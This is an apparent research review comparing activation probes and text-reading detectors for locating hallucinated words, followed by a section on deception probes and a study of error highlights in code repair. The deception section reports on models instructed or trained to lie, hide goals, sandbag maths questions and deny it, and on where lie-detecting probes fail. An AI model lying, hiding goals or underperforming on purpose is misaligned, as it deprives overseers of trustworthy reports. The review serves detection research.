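Min and colleagues also tested whether the marks helped GPT-4o mini fix its own wrong solutions. With up to three tries, it corrected 16.9% of them when told only that the answer was wrong, and 19.9% when also given TokenHD's marks. It corrected 20.3% when given the marks from GPT-5 and o3 that served as the answer key, so better marks would have made little difference. This is probably because GPT-4o mini often couldn't solve the problem even with the error marked.

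### Treating a strong model's labels as the truth

TokenHD's scores measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3, which may not always be right about where a solution goes wrong. The known answer to each problem is a partial check, because it shows whether the solution failed but not which step caused the failure.

The test also leaves out the errors that would reveal this weakness. It includes faulty solutions only if GPT-5 and o3 marked something in them. If a solution ends in a wrong answer but neither model could find the mistake, the test excludes it, so a detector's score doesn't depend on whether it can find such mistakes.

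TokenHD may also have learned the marking style of the models that grade it, which could explain some of its lead over GPT-4.1. OpenAI made both graders and the two critics with the most weight, and Min and colleagues chose the weights to match the stronger models' labels. They kept the critics and graders separate so that the detector wouldn't simply copy its graders, but models from one company may still mark similar boundaries or miss similar errors.

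People rated the graders' marks highly, but they were reviewing existing marks with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A stronger test would be to have mathematicians mark a sample of solutions from scratch, including some in which GPT-5 and o3 found no errors.

Developers who plant errors in the training text, as Mishra and colleagues did for FAVA, don't need a judge because they know what they changed. But planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. FAVA scored only 0.24 on the real errors in FAVABench. The planted training data may not be the main cause, since no detector in the main comparison scored above 0.33 there.

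## Which is more reliable, a probe or a text-reading detector?

The scores for Obeso and colleagues' best probe and for LettuceDetect don't show which is better, because they measure different tasks. The probe's AUC of 0.90 on long answers doesn't depend on a threshold and covers only the entities that a labelling model had already picked out. LettuceDetect's F1 of 0.59 measures how well it finds unsupported characters across the whole answer at one threshold.

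A single set of predictions can look excellent on one measure and poor on the other. The Lovelace reply has 39 words, of which three are false: "1848", "married" and the last "Babbage". It also has ten entities, of which two are false: "1848" and the last "Babbage". Suppose a detector gives the words these scores:

| Words | Score | False? |
|---|---|---|
| 1848 | 0.9 | yes |
| Babbage (last sentence) | 0.8 | yes |
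| daughter, born, published, notes, design | 0.7 | no |
| 1815 | 0.6 | no |
| married | 0.3 | yes |
| the other 30 words | under 0.3 | no |

Both false entities score higher than all eight true ones, so the AUC over entities is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the detector marks eight words, only two of them false, and misses the false word "married". Its F1 over all words is 0.36. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would increase the F1 to 0.80 and leave the AUC unchanged.

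Real detectors show the same gap. Itkin trained a network to label each token using the text before and after it. On RAGTruth, the network has an AUC of 0.840 but a token F1 of 0.257. It catches about 65% of the false words, but only about 16% of the words it marks are false, because false words make up 5.6% of the text.

### Probes against older text-based tools

A fair comparison has both kinds of detector judge the same text. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* They had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from lists of attributes. Three annotators marked the fewest words that would have to change to correct each response, and a token counted as false if at least two had marked it.

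The team trained probes on the activations of the model that wrote the answers. The best version combined probes from every layer, each taking a weighted average of the activations across the answer. The table shows the F1 for deciding whether an answer contained any error. "Guessing" means labelling answers at random, at whatever rate gave the best F1.

| Method | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
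|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Best text-based tool | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on planted errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Guessing | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The probe did better than the text-reading detectors on all three tasks, but it had the advantage of being trained on human-marked answers from each task. Most of the detectors were general-purpose, with only their thresholds adjusted. A text-reading detector trained on the same answers would have been harder to beat.

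The text-based tools also judged only whole answers, so the probe's ability to locate false words was compared with that of the expert, who had studied the marked training data. On a version of span F1 that gives credit for partial overlap, the probe scored 0.55 to the expert's 0.40 on summaries, 0.81 to 0.84 on conversation, and 0.56 to 0.56 on restaurants. The expert probably found summaries hardest because checking them meant reading a whole article.

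The probes did much worse on unfamiliar material. A probe trained on planted errors was no better than guessing at finding real errors in restaurant descriptions. One trained on news summaries had an F1 of 0.06 on restaurants, compared with 0.86 for a probe trained on the same number of restaurant descriptions. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that training on more varied tasks might help, but they acknowledge there may be no hallucination signal common to all tasks.

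### Uncertainty, prompting and training in 14 languages

Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, which introduced the PsiloQA dataset. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages, and 24 models answered them without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and a reference answer, and marked the false words. Labelling some 70,000 answers this way cost about $535.

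Three people checked 100 of the English answers. The overlap between GPT-4o's marks and their combined marks was 0.71, not far below the 0.77 between pairs of people.

The next table averages the results over the 14 languages. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so it needs no threshold. FActScore splits an answer into claims and has GPT-4o check each one. Rykov and colleagues scored each word by how often it appeared in the claims GPT-4o rejected.

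| Method | Character overlap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual encoder trained on PsiloQA | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with three examples | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| LettuceDetect (smaller version) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Focus (adjusted word probabilities) | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The trained encoder did clearly better, but it was trained on GPT-4o's marks and scored on how well it reproduced them. It could also check the answer against the Wikipedia passage, which Focus didn't have. Rykov and colleagues didn't include a trained activation probe, so their results show that training and evidence help, but not that text is a better input than activations.

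The overlap scores also need a baseline. In English, Focus and two other uncertainty measures all scored exactly 0.4569, probably because the best threshold for each one marked the entire answer. If so, marking everything in English scores 0.46, which is higher than both LettuceDetect (0.43) and the prompted Qwen model (0.40).

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did train a probe, and in *SpanUQ* they compared it with methods that read several answers to the same question. To make labels, they had a model answer each question 20 more times. Another model judged whether each new answer supported or contradicted each claim in the original. The label for a claim is

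u = contradicting answers ÷ (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If 12 of 20 other answers date Lovelace's notes to 1843, four date them to 1848 and four give no date, the claim that they appeared in 1848 gets a label of 0.75, because 12 of the 16 answers that give a date contradict it. The probe learns to predict this label from the activations for one answer, so once trained it doesn't need the other 20.

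In the most useful test, people had judged 2,000 spans and found 18.6% of them wrong. The error rates Zhang and colleagues report imply that flagging the highest-scoring 20% of spans would catch about 102 of the 186 errors in every 1,000 spans. SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers, would catch about 57. However, it gave every span in an answer the same score, so it couldn't distinguish false spans from true ones in the same answer.

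Like semantic entropy, the labels miss errors that a model makes every time, so the probe learns to treat those errors as safe.

### Trained probes against trained text readers

Few studies have tested a trained probe and a trained text-reading detector on the same answers. Two from 2026 did so on RAGTruth, with opposite results.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) compare a probe with LettuceDetect, a text-reading detector that Kovács and Recski also built. They run the source, question and answer through a separate open model, the observer. The probe averages the observer's activations over the answer at a middle layer, then uses a weighted sum of these averages to estimate whether the answer contains an unsupported statement. Both detectors were trained on RAGTruth and tested on the same 2,700 answers.

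| Detector | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (larger version) | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Both combined | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The probe ranked answers better, but LettuceDetect classified them better at the default threshold. Most of the probe's lead came from summaries, where its AUC was 0.838, compared with 0.746 for LettuceDetect. LettuceDetect was slightly ahead on descriptions written from structured data, probably because copied details are easy to match to their source.

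The combined score is 0.45 times LettuceDetect's highest token score plus 0.55 times the probe's score. Rathmayr and colleagues chose these weights using the test answers, but equal weights would have given the same AUC to three decimals and an F1 of 0.804, so the gain from combining the detectors is real. This gain suggests the two detectors often miss different errors.

These verdicts apply to whole answers, so they don't show which detector would place marks more accurately. A tool could use the combined score to choose which answers need marks and LettuceDetect to place them, though Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test this.

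Itkin compared probes with a text-reading network word by word. The probes used the activations of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for each model's own answers. The text-reading network used 33 features, including overlap with the source, signs of contradiction, and word probabilities from a small outside model.

| Detector | AUC on Llama-2-7B's answers | AUC on Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.54 | 0.57 |
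| Sequence network reading activations | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Sequence network reading text features | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Sequence network reading both | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Adding activations to the text features made the results worse. Itkin concludes that the activations don't reliably show which tokens are false, and trying all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B didn't change the result.

The conclusion that the activations carry almost no signal looks too strong. *External Observers May See More Clearly* describes a probe on the same Mistral model, also tested on RAGTruth answers. Its average precision at finding the first token of a false span was 0.172, compared with 0.005 for guessing. The test had only 57 such tokens, but the gap is too wide to fit that conclusion.

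The way Itkin trained the probes may explain some of the difference. The probes took in 16,384 numbers per token, which gave them many ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Rathmayr and colleagues had this problem with their largest observer. With a weight for every activation, their probe had an AUC of 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.801 on new ones. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers raised the AUC on new answers to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked at least as well. A poorly constrained probe can therefore do worse than a text-reading detector even if the activations contain the information it needs.

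### Attention patterns

Some detectors use a different part of the model's internal computation, called attention. When a language model processes a token, it assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. The model does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, measured three things for each token and head: how much attention the token gets from later tokens, how evenly that attention is spread among them, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention. The last of these is

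−Σ a(j) ln a(j) ÷ ln n

where a(j) is the weight on token j and n is the number of tokens available. With four tokens available, equal weights of 0.25 give a score of 1. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12. Ogasa and Arase expected attention to be less balanced when a model writes something unsupported.

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gets 3,072 measurements, three per head. A small network uses these to label each token, taking neighbouring labels into account. Llama-3-8B didn't write the RAGTruth answers, so this method also works on text from closed models.

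For comparison, Ogasa and Arase fine-tuned the same models to read the text and return the false spans. The table shows token F1.

| Detector | Questions | Descriptions from data | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to read text | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Attention in Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to read text | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

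The fine-tuned text-reading detector worked better on answers to questions, and the attention probe had a small lead on most other tasks. The difference was clearest in descriptions, where the probe on Llama-3-8B caught 65% of the tokens that plainly contradicted the data, compared with 44% for the text-reading detector. In answers to questions, both missed more than 90% of such tokens.

Ogasa and Arase also tested Lookback Lens, an earlier method that measures how much attention goes to the source and how much to the newly written text. It had an F1 of 0 on summaries because it had learned to label almost everything as correct. But the same measurements were useful in Itkin's tests on RAGTruth answers from open models, where they gave an AUC of 0.73 with a simple classifier and 0.84 with a sequence network. Adding the attention measurements to the text features raised the AUC from 0.82 to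 0.87, so they contained information that the text features lacked.

### What a probe measures on another model's text

Several studies have found that the activations of a different model reading the finished text work about as well for probing as those of the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues found only a small loss. CH-Wang and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B's answers through the 7B and 70B versions and found no significant difference in detection. These results weaken the argument for activation probes, which is that a model's activations contain information about its answer that the text doesn't show.

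A probe on a model other than the one that generated the text is a kind of text-reading detector. Like other such detectors, it uses only the text and what the reading model learned in training, but its result is computed from that model's activations instead of its written output.

Such an outside reader can pick up how hard the question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving probes only the question, before any answer existed. The probes predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage.

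The full test sets can hide an advantage, though, because the models usually succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the factual ones). If a probe on Gemma detects only whether Gemma will be right, it will also be right about Llama on about 80% of those questions.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which grew in the later layers. On mathematics questions, they still had no advantage. This suggests that the activations contain a little private information about whether the model can recall a fact. Probes that also read the answer might find more.

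*External Observers May See More Clearly*, the smaller study of false spans, reports that SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, was slightly better than Mistral-7B at finding where Mistral's own errors began. With one type of classifier, average precision was 0.242 for SmolLM2 and 0.221 for Mistral. With a simpler classifier, Mistral did better, scoring 0.172 to SmolLM2's 0.130. The study used only one training run and 57 errors, so it isn't clear which model has the advantage.

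Probing a reading model's activations can still be a good way to get its verdict. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each reading model directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, and got AUCs between 0.42 and 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on the same models. They tried only one prompt, and a better one would probably narrow the gap.

A text-reading detector is harder for a probe to beat when it has been trained for the task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. A probe on the activations for the prompt and first 48 tokens predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUC 0.118 higher than that of a classifier based on word counts. The probe didn't beat a fine-tuned language model that read the text.

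### Choosing between them

In practice, the choice often depends less on accuracy than on what the developer has access to.

| | Probe on the writing model | Probe on another model | Text-reading detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Needs the writing model's activations | Needs any suitable open model | Needs none from the writing model |
| Delay | Can score tokens during writing; Zhang and colleagues' probe adds under 3% to one pass through the model | 60–198 milliseconds per finished answer | 53–81 milliseconds for LettuceDetect; longer for a prompted model that reasons |
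| Cost | Labelled answers and a new probe for each model | Labelled answers, plus an extra model to run | Labelled answers for a trained detector; a fee per answer for a prompted one |
| Evidence | Can work without any | Can work without any, but Rathmayr and colleagues supplied the source | Usually needs a source or a search; a prompted model can use memory |
| Facts the model never learned | Can only signal that a detail is unfamiliar | The same, for the reading model | Can check them if the evidence covers them |
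| New kinds of text | F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.06 in the worst case | AUC of 0.64–0.94 on another dataset | Overlap fell from 0.72 to between 0.14 and 0.59 |

Rathmayr and colleagues measured the delays in the last two columns on the same type of processor. A small observer took 60 milliseconds and the larger LettuceDetect took 81. Running both at once took about a third longer than running the slower one alone.

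Evidence matters most for facts that no model could have learned, such as last week's sales at a small company. A probe without a source can't tell a correct figure from a wrong one, since both are equally unfamiliar to the model. Either kind of detector can check the figure if it has the sales report. A probe on the writing model has a clearer advantage when the model writes a long answer from memory and there is no document to check and no time to search.

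Neither kind is dependable on new text. The figures in the last row use different measures and can't be compared directly, but all include large losses. The text-reading example is an encoder that Rykov and colleagues trained on the English part of PsiloQA. Its overlap was 0.72 on answers similar to its training data, 0.59 on Mu-SHROOM, 0.31 on HalluEntity and 0.14 on FAVABench. The trained detectors in SHAM-Bench also lost much of their lead outside their training data.

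Switching to a new writing model seems to affect a probe less than switching to a new task. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of six models' answers out of training, the probe's AUC on that model changed by no more than about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023, and a threshold can still become unsuitable when the error rate changes. About 35% of all test answers contained errors, but only about 10% of those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did. On those two models' answers, the probe's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.40, and combining the probe with LettuceDetect raised F1 only to between 0.56 and 0.58. A developer who switches to a more accurate model would therefore need to label a sample of its answers and reset the threshold, even if the detector still ranks them well.

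## Do the marks also catch statements the model has reason to know are false?

A language model can write a false date for different reasons. It may be guessing because it never learned the right one. It may have learned a wrong one because the mistake is common in its training text. Or it may write a wrong date despite having learned the right one, for instance because it is following an instruction or playing a role. Researchers usually reserve the word "lie" for this last case, in which the model states something it believes to be false.

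*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) says a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. For example, if a model dates Lovelace's notes to 1843 however the question is phrased, it believes that date in this sense.

The table compares a perfect fact-checker with a perfect lie detector.

| The model believes | It writes | Kind of statement | Fact-checker flags it | Lie detector flags it |
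|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing definite | 1848 | Guess | Yes | No |
| 1848 | 1848 | Repeated misconception | Yes | No |
| 1843 | 1848 | Lie | Yes | Yes |
| 1848 | 1843 | Lie that happens to be true | No | Yes |

The last row is odd but follows from the definition, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, point out.

Guesses, misconceptions and lies may look different in a model's activations. When a model guesses, the date is unfamiliar to it, and entity probes probably detect this. A misconception is harder to detect because the wrong date appeared many times in the training data, so recalling it may look just like recalling a fact. When a model lies, its activations may contain the correct date along with whatever led it to write another. A probe trained on guesses might still flag the lie if "1848" looks out of place next to Lovelace's name, but its training included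 no examples of lies.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that lies and ordinary mistakes differ inside Llama-3.1-8B. The model's activations for correct answers were closer to those for ordinary mistakes than to those for lies. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads also reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. But the prompt told the model to lie, so part of the difference may come from that instruction.

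### From token scores to a verdict

A deception probe usually computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, as a linear entity probe does. It then averages the token scores over the whole answer:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

The best-known example comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* in February 2025. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reuse its training design:

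1. Take a true statement and cut off the end, leaving something like "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".
2. Put this fragment in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive.
3. Train the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.

The sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, so the difference should reflect the model's intention to deceive.

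Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios that included hiding insider trading and playing characters with a reason to lie. According to Huan and colleagues' summary, the probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate.

The second figure depends heavily on the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the detector compares that threshold with an average over the answer. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught in the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%, but doesn't affect the AUC.

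*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by AI agents that had an AUC of 0.979 but missed many deceptive runs when the false positive rate was low. It caught 56.8% of them at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

### Other kinds of lie

The Liars' Bench collection (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers lies that open models tell for different reasons and about different things. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained linear probes on outright fabrications and tested them on four parts of the collection. The table shows the probes' AUC for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths in the network.

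| Lie | One fifth of the way through | Two thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating what it is, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An AUC of 0.13 means the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive 87% of the time. The original Liars' Bench paper reported a similar figure, 0.12, for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. An honest answer in this test admits to dangerous knowledge, and the probe may score this as closer to misbehaviour than a polite denial. But the activations do contain a usable signal. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model afterwards whether it had been deceptive, and trained a new probe on half of the resulting activations. The new probe scored about 0.95 on the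 other half.

Lies that a model tells without being instructed to are also hard to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed lies but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones. At the threshold used, it flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper describes the missed lies as subtle, so they may be harder for any detector to catch.

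Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. For a probe built to the Goldowsky-Dill design, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models, where guessing scores 0.5. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold explains part of the drop.

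More training data seems to help a lot. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They trained several kinds of probe on the data and tested one, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. It distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUC above 0.90 for five of the eight models. But asking the model if it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 to the probe's 0.908.

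### Do the high scores fall on the false words?

A probe can be excellent at recognising deceptive answers and useless for highlighting them. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens, of which only the two in "1848" are false:

- **Probe A** gives every token in this answer 0.6, and every token in an honest answer 0.2. It separates the answers perfectly, but a display using its scores would colour all 40 tokens or none.
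- **Probe B** gives the two false tokens 0.9 and the others 0.1. It finds the error exactly, but averaging hides it, as it can with claims, and the whole answer scores only 0.14.

The usual training method favours something like Probe A. In the Goldowsky-Dill design, both sets contain the same fragments, all taken from true statements, so the probe can learn from them only how the instruction changes the activations, not which words are false.

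Several findings suggest this happens in practice. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could tell honest instructions from deceptive ones even when the response stated no answer that could be true or false, so the high scores in that test can't have come from false words.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When the true answers came from a normal assistant and the false ones from a character, one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes had an AUC of 0.86 on Llama 3.3 70B. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, it fell to 0.44. The probe had apparently relied on the prompt more than on the answer.

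In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. On questions like this, the same probe had an AUC of 0.17, so it usually rated the wrong answer in the right format as more honest.

von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe on examples in which the model had been told to give wrong answers, so that obedience no longer went with truth. Its AUC on the character test was 0.976 with the same prompt for both answers. But it takes its score from the marker at the end of the answer, so it doesn't show where the lie is. The probes in *Telling FIBS* don't either, when they score the model's reply to a follow-up question about its answer.

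Huan and colleagues come closest to checking whether the marks land on the false words. They plotted a lying score for each token in an honest and a dishonest answer about artificial intelligence. The scores were higher in the dishonest answer, especially on the words that made up the lie. This is encouraging, but it is one example, and they didn't measure how often the highest scores fell on false words.

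A proper test would use answers that mix lies with true statements under a single prompt. People would mark the false words, and researchers would check whether the probe scored those words higher than the others in the same answer. None of these deception studies reports such a test. Until one does, a deception score is better used to warn about the whole answer than to colour particular words.

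### Knowing what the model believes

To label a false statement as a lie, researchers need to know what the model believed when it wrote it. Smith and colleagues argue that this is the main obstacle to progress. Chughtai, one of the three, also worked on the Goldowsky-Dill probes. Their concern is with strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways in which an apparent example can mislead:

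- **Reflex.** A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may simply have learned a response to the name, without any aim of misleading her.
- **Role play.** One test casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, whom the President questions about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's false answer included stage directions such as "My voice is steady and firm", which suggests it was writing fiction.
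- **Changed beliefs.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. The prompt may have changed what it believed about itself, which would make its answer honest.

The argument shows that researchers can't yet test deception probes on the cases that matter most, because they lack examples with reliable labels, but it doesn't show that the probes fail.

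One reply is to drop the question of intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for false statements that the model makes knowingly, and they train mostly on cases where the conversation itself establishes the truth. If a tool reports that a file is missing and the model then says it is there, the statement can be labeled without deciding why the model made it. Smith and colleagues had thought this approach promising, but warned that role play and changed beliefs would still cause problems.

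Cooney and colleagues instead looked for evidence of the model's belief in outputs other than the lie. They trained one model to believe that the user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine verb form, and its written reasoning mentioned that the user was female. This is good evidence of a belief, but as they acknowledge, the method is circular. Proving that a model believes something is a kind of lie detection, so the tests can include only lies that some method can already expose.

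Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant with no reason to lie. The claims of a flat-earther character played by the model therefore count as lies. This definition makes labelling much easier and suits readers, who could be misled whether or not the model is playing a character, but it decides by definition whether role play can be lying.

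The same problem arises whenever a probe and a label disagree. One of the eight models with hidden goals had learned to do badly on mathematics questions and deny it. The probe's AUC on its denials was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked, so the label would be wrong rather than the probe. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports their explanation. But the low AUC alone couldn't have shown whether the probe or the label was wrong.

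Some answers labelled as lies in Liars' Bench may have been correct. When Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the hazardous multiple-choice questions, it disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B and 13% of the honest answers.

### Checking the statement instead

A detector that reads the text and compares it with a good biography of Lovelace can flag "1848" whether the model guessed, repeated a mistake or lied. The reason hardly matters to an editor correcting the date. The detector can also mark the year itself, because the biography contradicts that particular detail.

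But the evidence has to be independent of the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Chinese models on politically sensitive questions, which these models often answer by repeating the government's position. The team used a Claude model to judge the answers because another model with the same training might accept them. Smith and colleagues argue more generally that this kind of detector catches a lie only if it has the right answer.

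Outside evidence is least useful when a model makes claims about itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them had. No biography or web search could show which model's denials were false, but their probe told the two models' denials apart with an AUC of 0.995.

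## Do highlights help professionals find and fix errors?

Highlights can change how an editor treats marked errors, unmarked errors, and correct text, and they also change how long the work takes. A study that counted only corrections to highlighted errors would miss the errors that editors overlooked because nothing marked them, the time they spent checking correct text, and any mistakes they added to it.

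### How many errors must the detector find?

A simple model with invented numbers shows when the gains outweigh the losses. Suppose editors catch 50% of the errors in text without highlights. In text with highlights, they catch 80% of the errors that the tool has marked, but only 30% of those it has missed, because they trust unmarked text too much. If r is the detector's recall, the share of all errors that they catch is

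0.8r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.5r

Highlights help only if this is more than 0.5, so r has to be above 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. For a text with 100 errors, the model gives:

| Detector's recall | Caught inside highlights | Caught outside | Total | Compared with no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 24 | 40 | 10 fewer |
| 40% | 32 | 18 | 50 | the same |
| 70% | 56 | 9 | 65 | 15 more |
| 90% | 72 | 3 | 75 | 25 more |

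More generally, let u be the share of errors that editors catch unaided, h the share they catch when highlighted, and m the share they catch when the tool has marked other text but missed the error. Highlights then help if

r > (u − m) ÷ (h − m)

The threshold depends heavily on how carefully people read unmarked text. If they read it as carefully as before, any detector that finds some errors is better than no detector. If they catch only 10% of unmarked errors, the threshold rises from 40% to 57%.

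In the model, the errors a detector finds are as hard to notice as the ones it misses. Suppose instead that the detector finds 60% of errors, mostly obvious ones. Without highlights, editors would catch 70% of the errors it finds and 20% of the ones it misses, which is still 50% overall. If highlights raise the catch rate to 80% for the errors it finds and lower it to 10% for the ones it misses, editors catch 52% of all errors. The simple model would give 60%.

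False alarms, which the formula leaves out, can cancel most of the gain. The detector in the earlier example finds 35 of 50 false entities but also marks 95 true ones. In the simple model, its highlights lead the editor to catch seven or eight more errors. Checking the 95 false alarms at a minute each takes over an hour and a half, and if the editor wrongly changes 5% of them, the text gains about five new errors.

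### Programmers repairing code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues compared two kinds of highlight. Thirty employees of a large technology company each tried to fix mistakes in three short programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They had ten minutes per program and could test their code at any time. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

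Six other programmers had already repaired each program, and the tool highlighted as likely edits every token that at least four of them had changed. These highlights were therefore close to an answer key, whereas a tool for new code would have to predict the edits. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

One program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The highlights based on edits marked only that "0". The low-probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", probably because the code could have continued in several ways at those points.

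| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Low-probability highlights had no significant benefit on any of these measures. Highlights based on edits saved about a minute compared with low-probability highlights and 40 seconds compared with no highlights, though the 40-second saving fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed weren't significant either, but a study of 30 people could easily miss a real improvement.

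The time limit makes the results harder to interpret. Participants ran out of time in 70% of attempts with no highlights or with highlights based on low probability, compared with 44% of attempts with highlights based on edits. The true time savings may therefore be larger than the averages suggest. The time and accuracy results also partly overlap, because on two of the three programs everyone who finished in time passed all the tests.

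Highlights changed what people edited when they pointed to something plausible. When the tool highlighted tokens that others had edited, programmers changed or removed 65% of them, compared with 47% of the same tokens without highlights. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% with highlights and 23% without. One participant said of the low-probability highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Ignoring poor highlights limits the harm they can do, but any good ones among them get ignored too.

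The base 7 program had a second fault, a missing special case that the tests didn't check. No highlight could mark it because the code wasn't there. Three of the nine programmers who saw highlights based on edits left the fault in, compared with three of the ten who saw low-probability highlights and two of the eleven who saw none. The first group submitted the faulty program soonest, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 9.1 minutes for the low-probability group and 7.5 for the group without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance, but the groups are too small to tell. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

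Codex wrote these programs in 2022, and some of its mistakes were crude, such as using keywords from another programming language. Newer models make subtler errors. Programmers may overlook these, and a tool that learns from programmers' edits would then fail to highlight them.

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn and Kersken, 2025) found that highlights based on a speech recogniser's confidence also failed to make correcting transcripts more efficient, and they did not seem helpful to participants. The confidence-based detectors often missed errors or raised many false alarms.

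### Translators with four kinds of text

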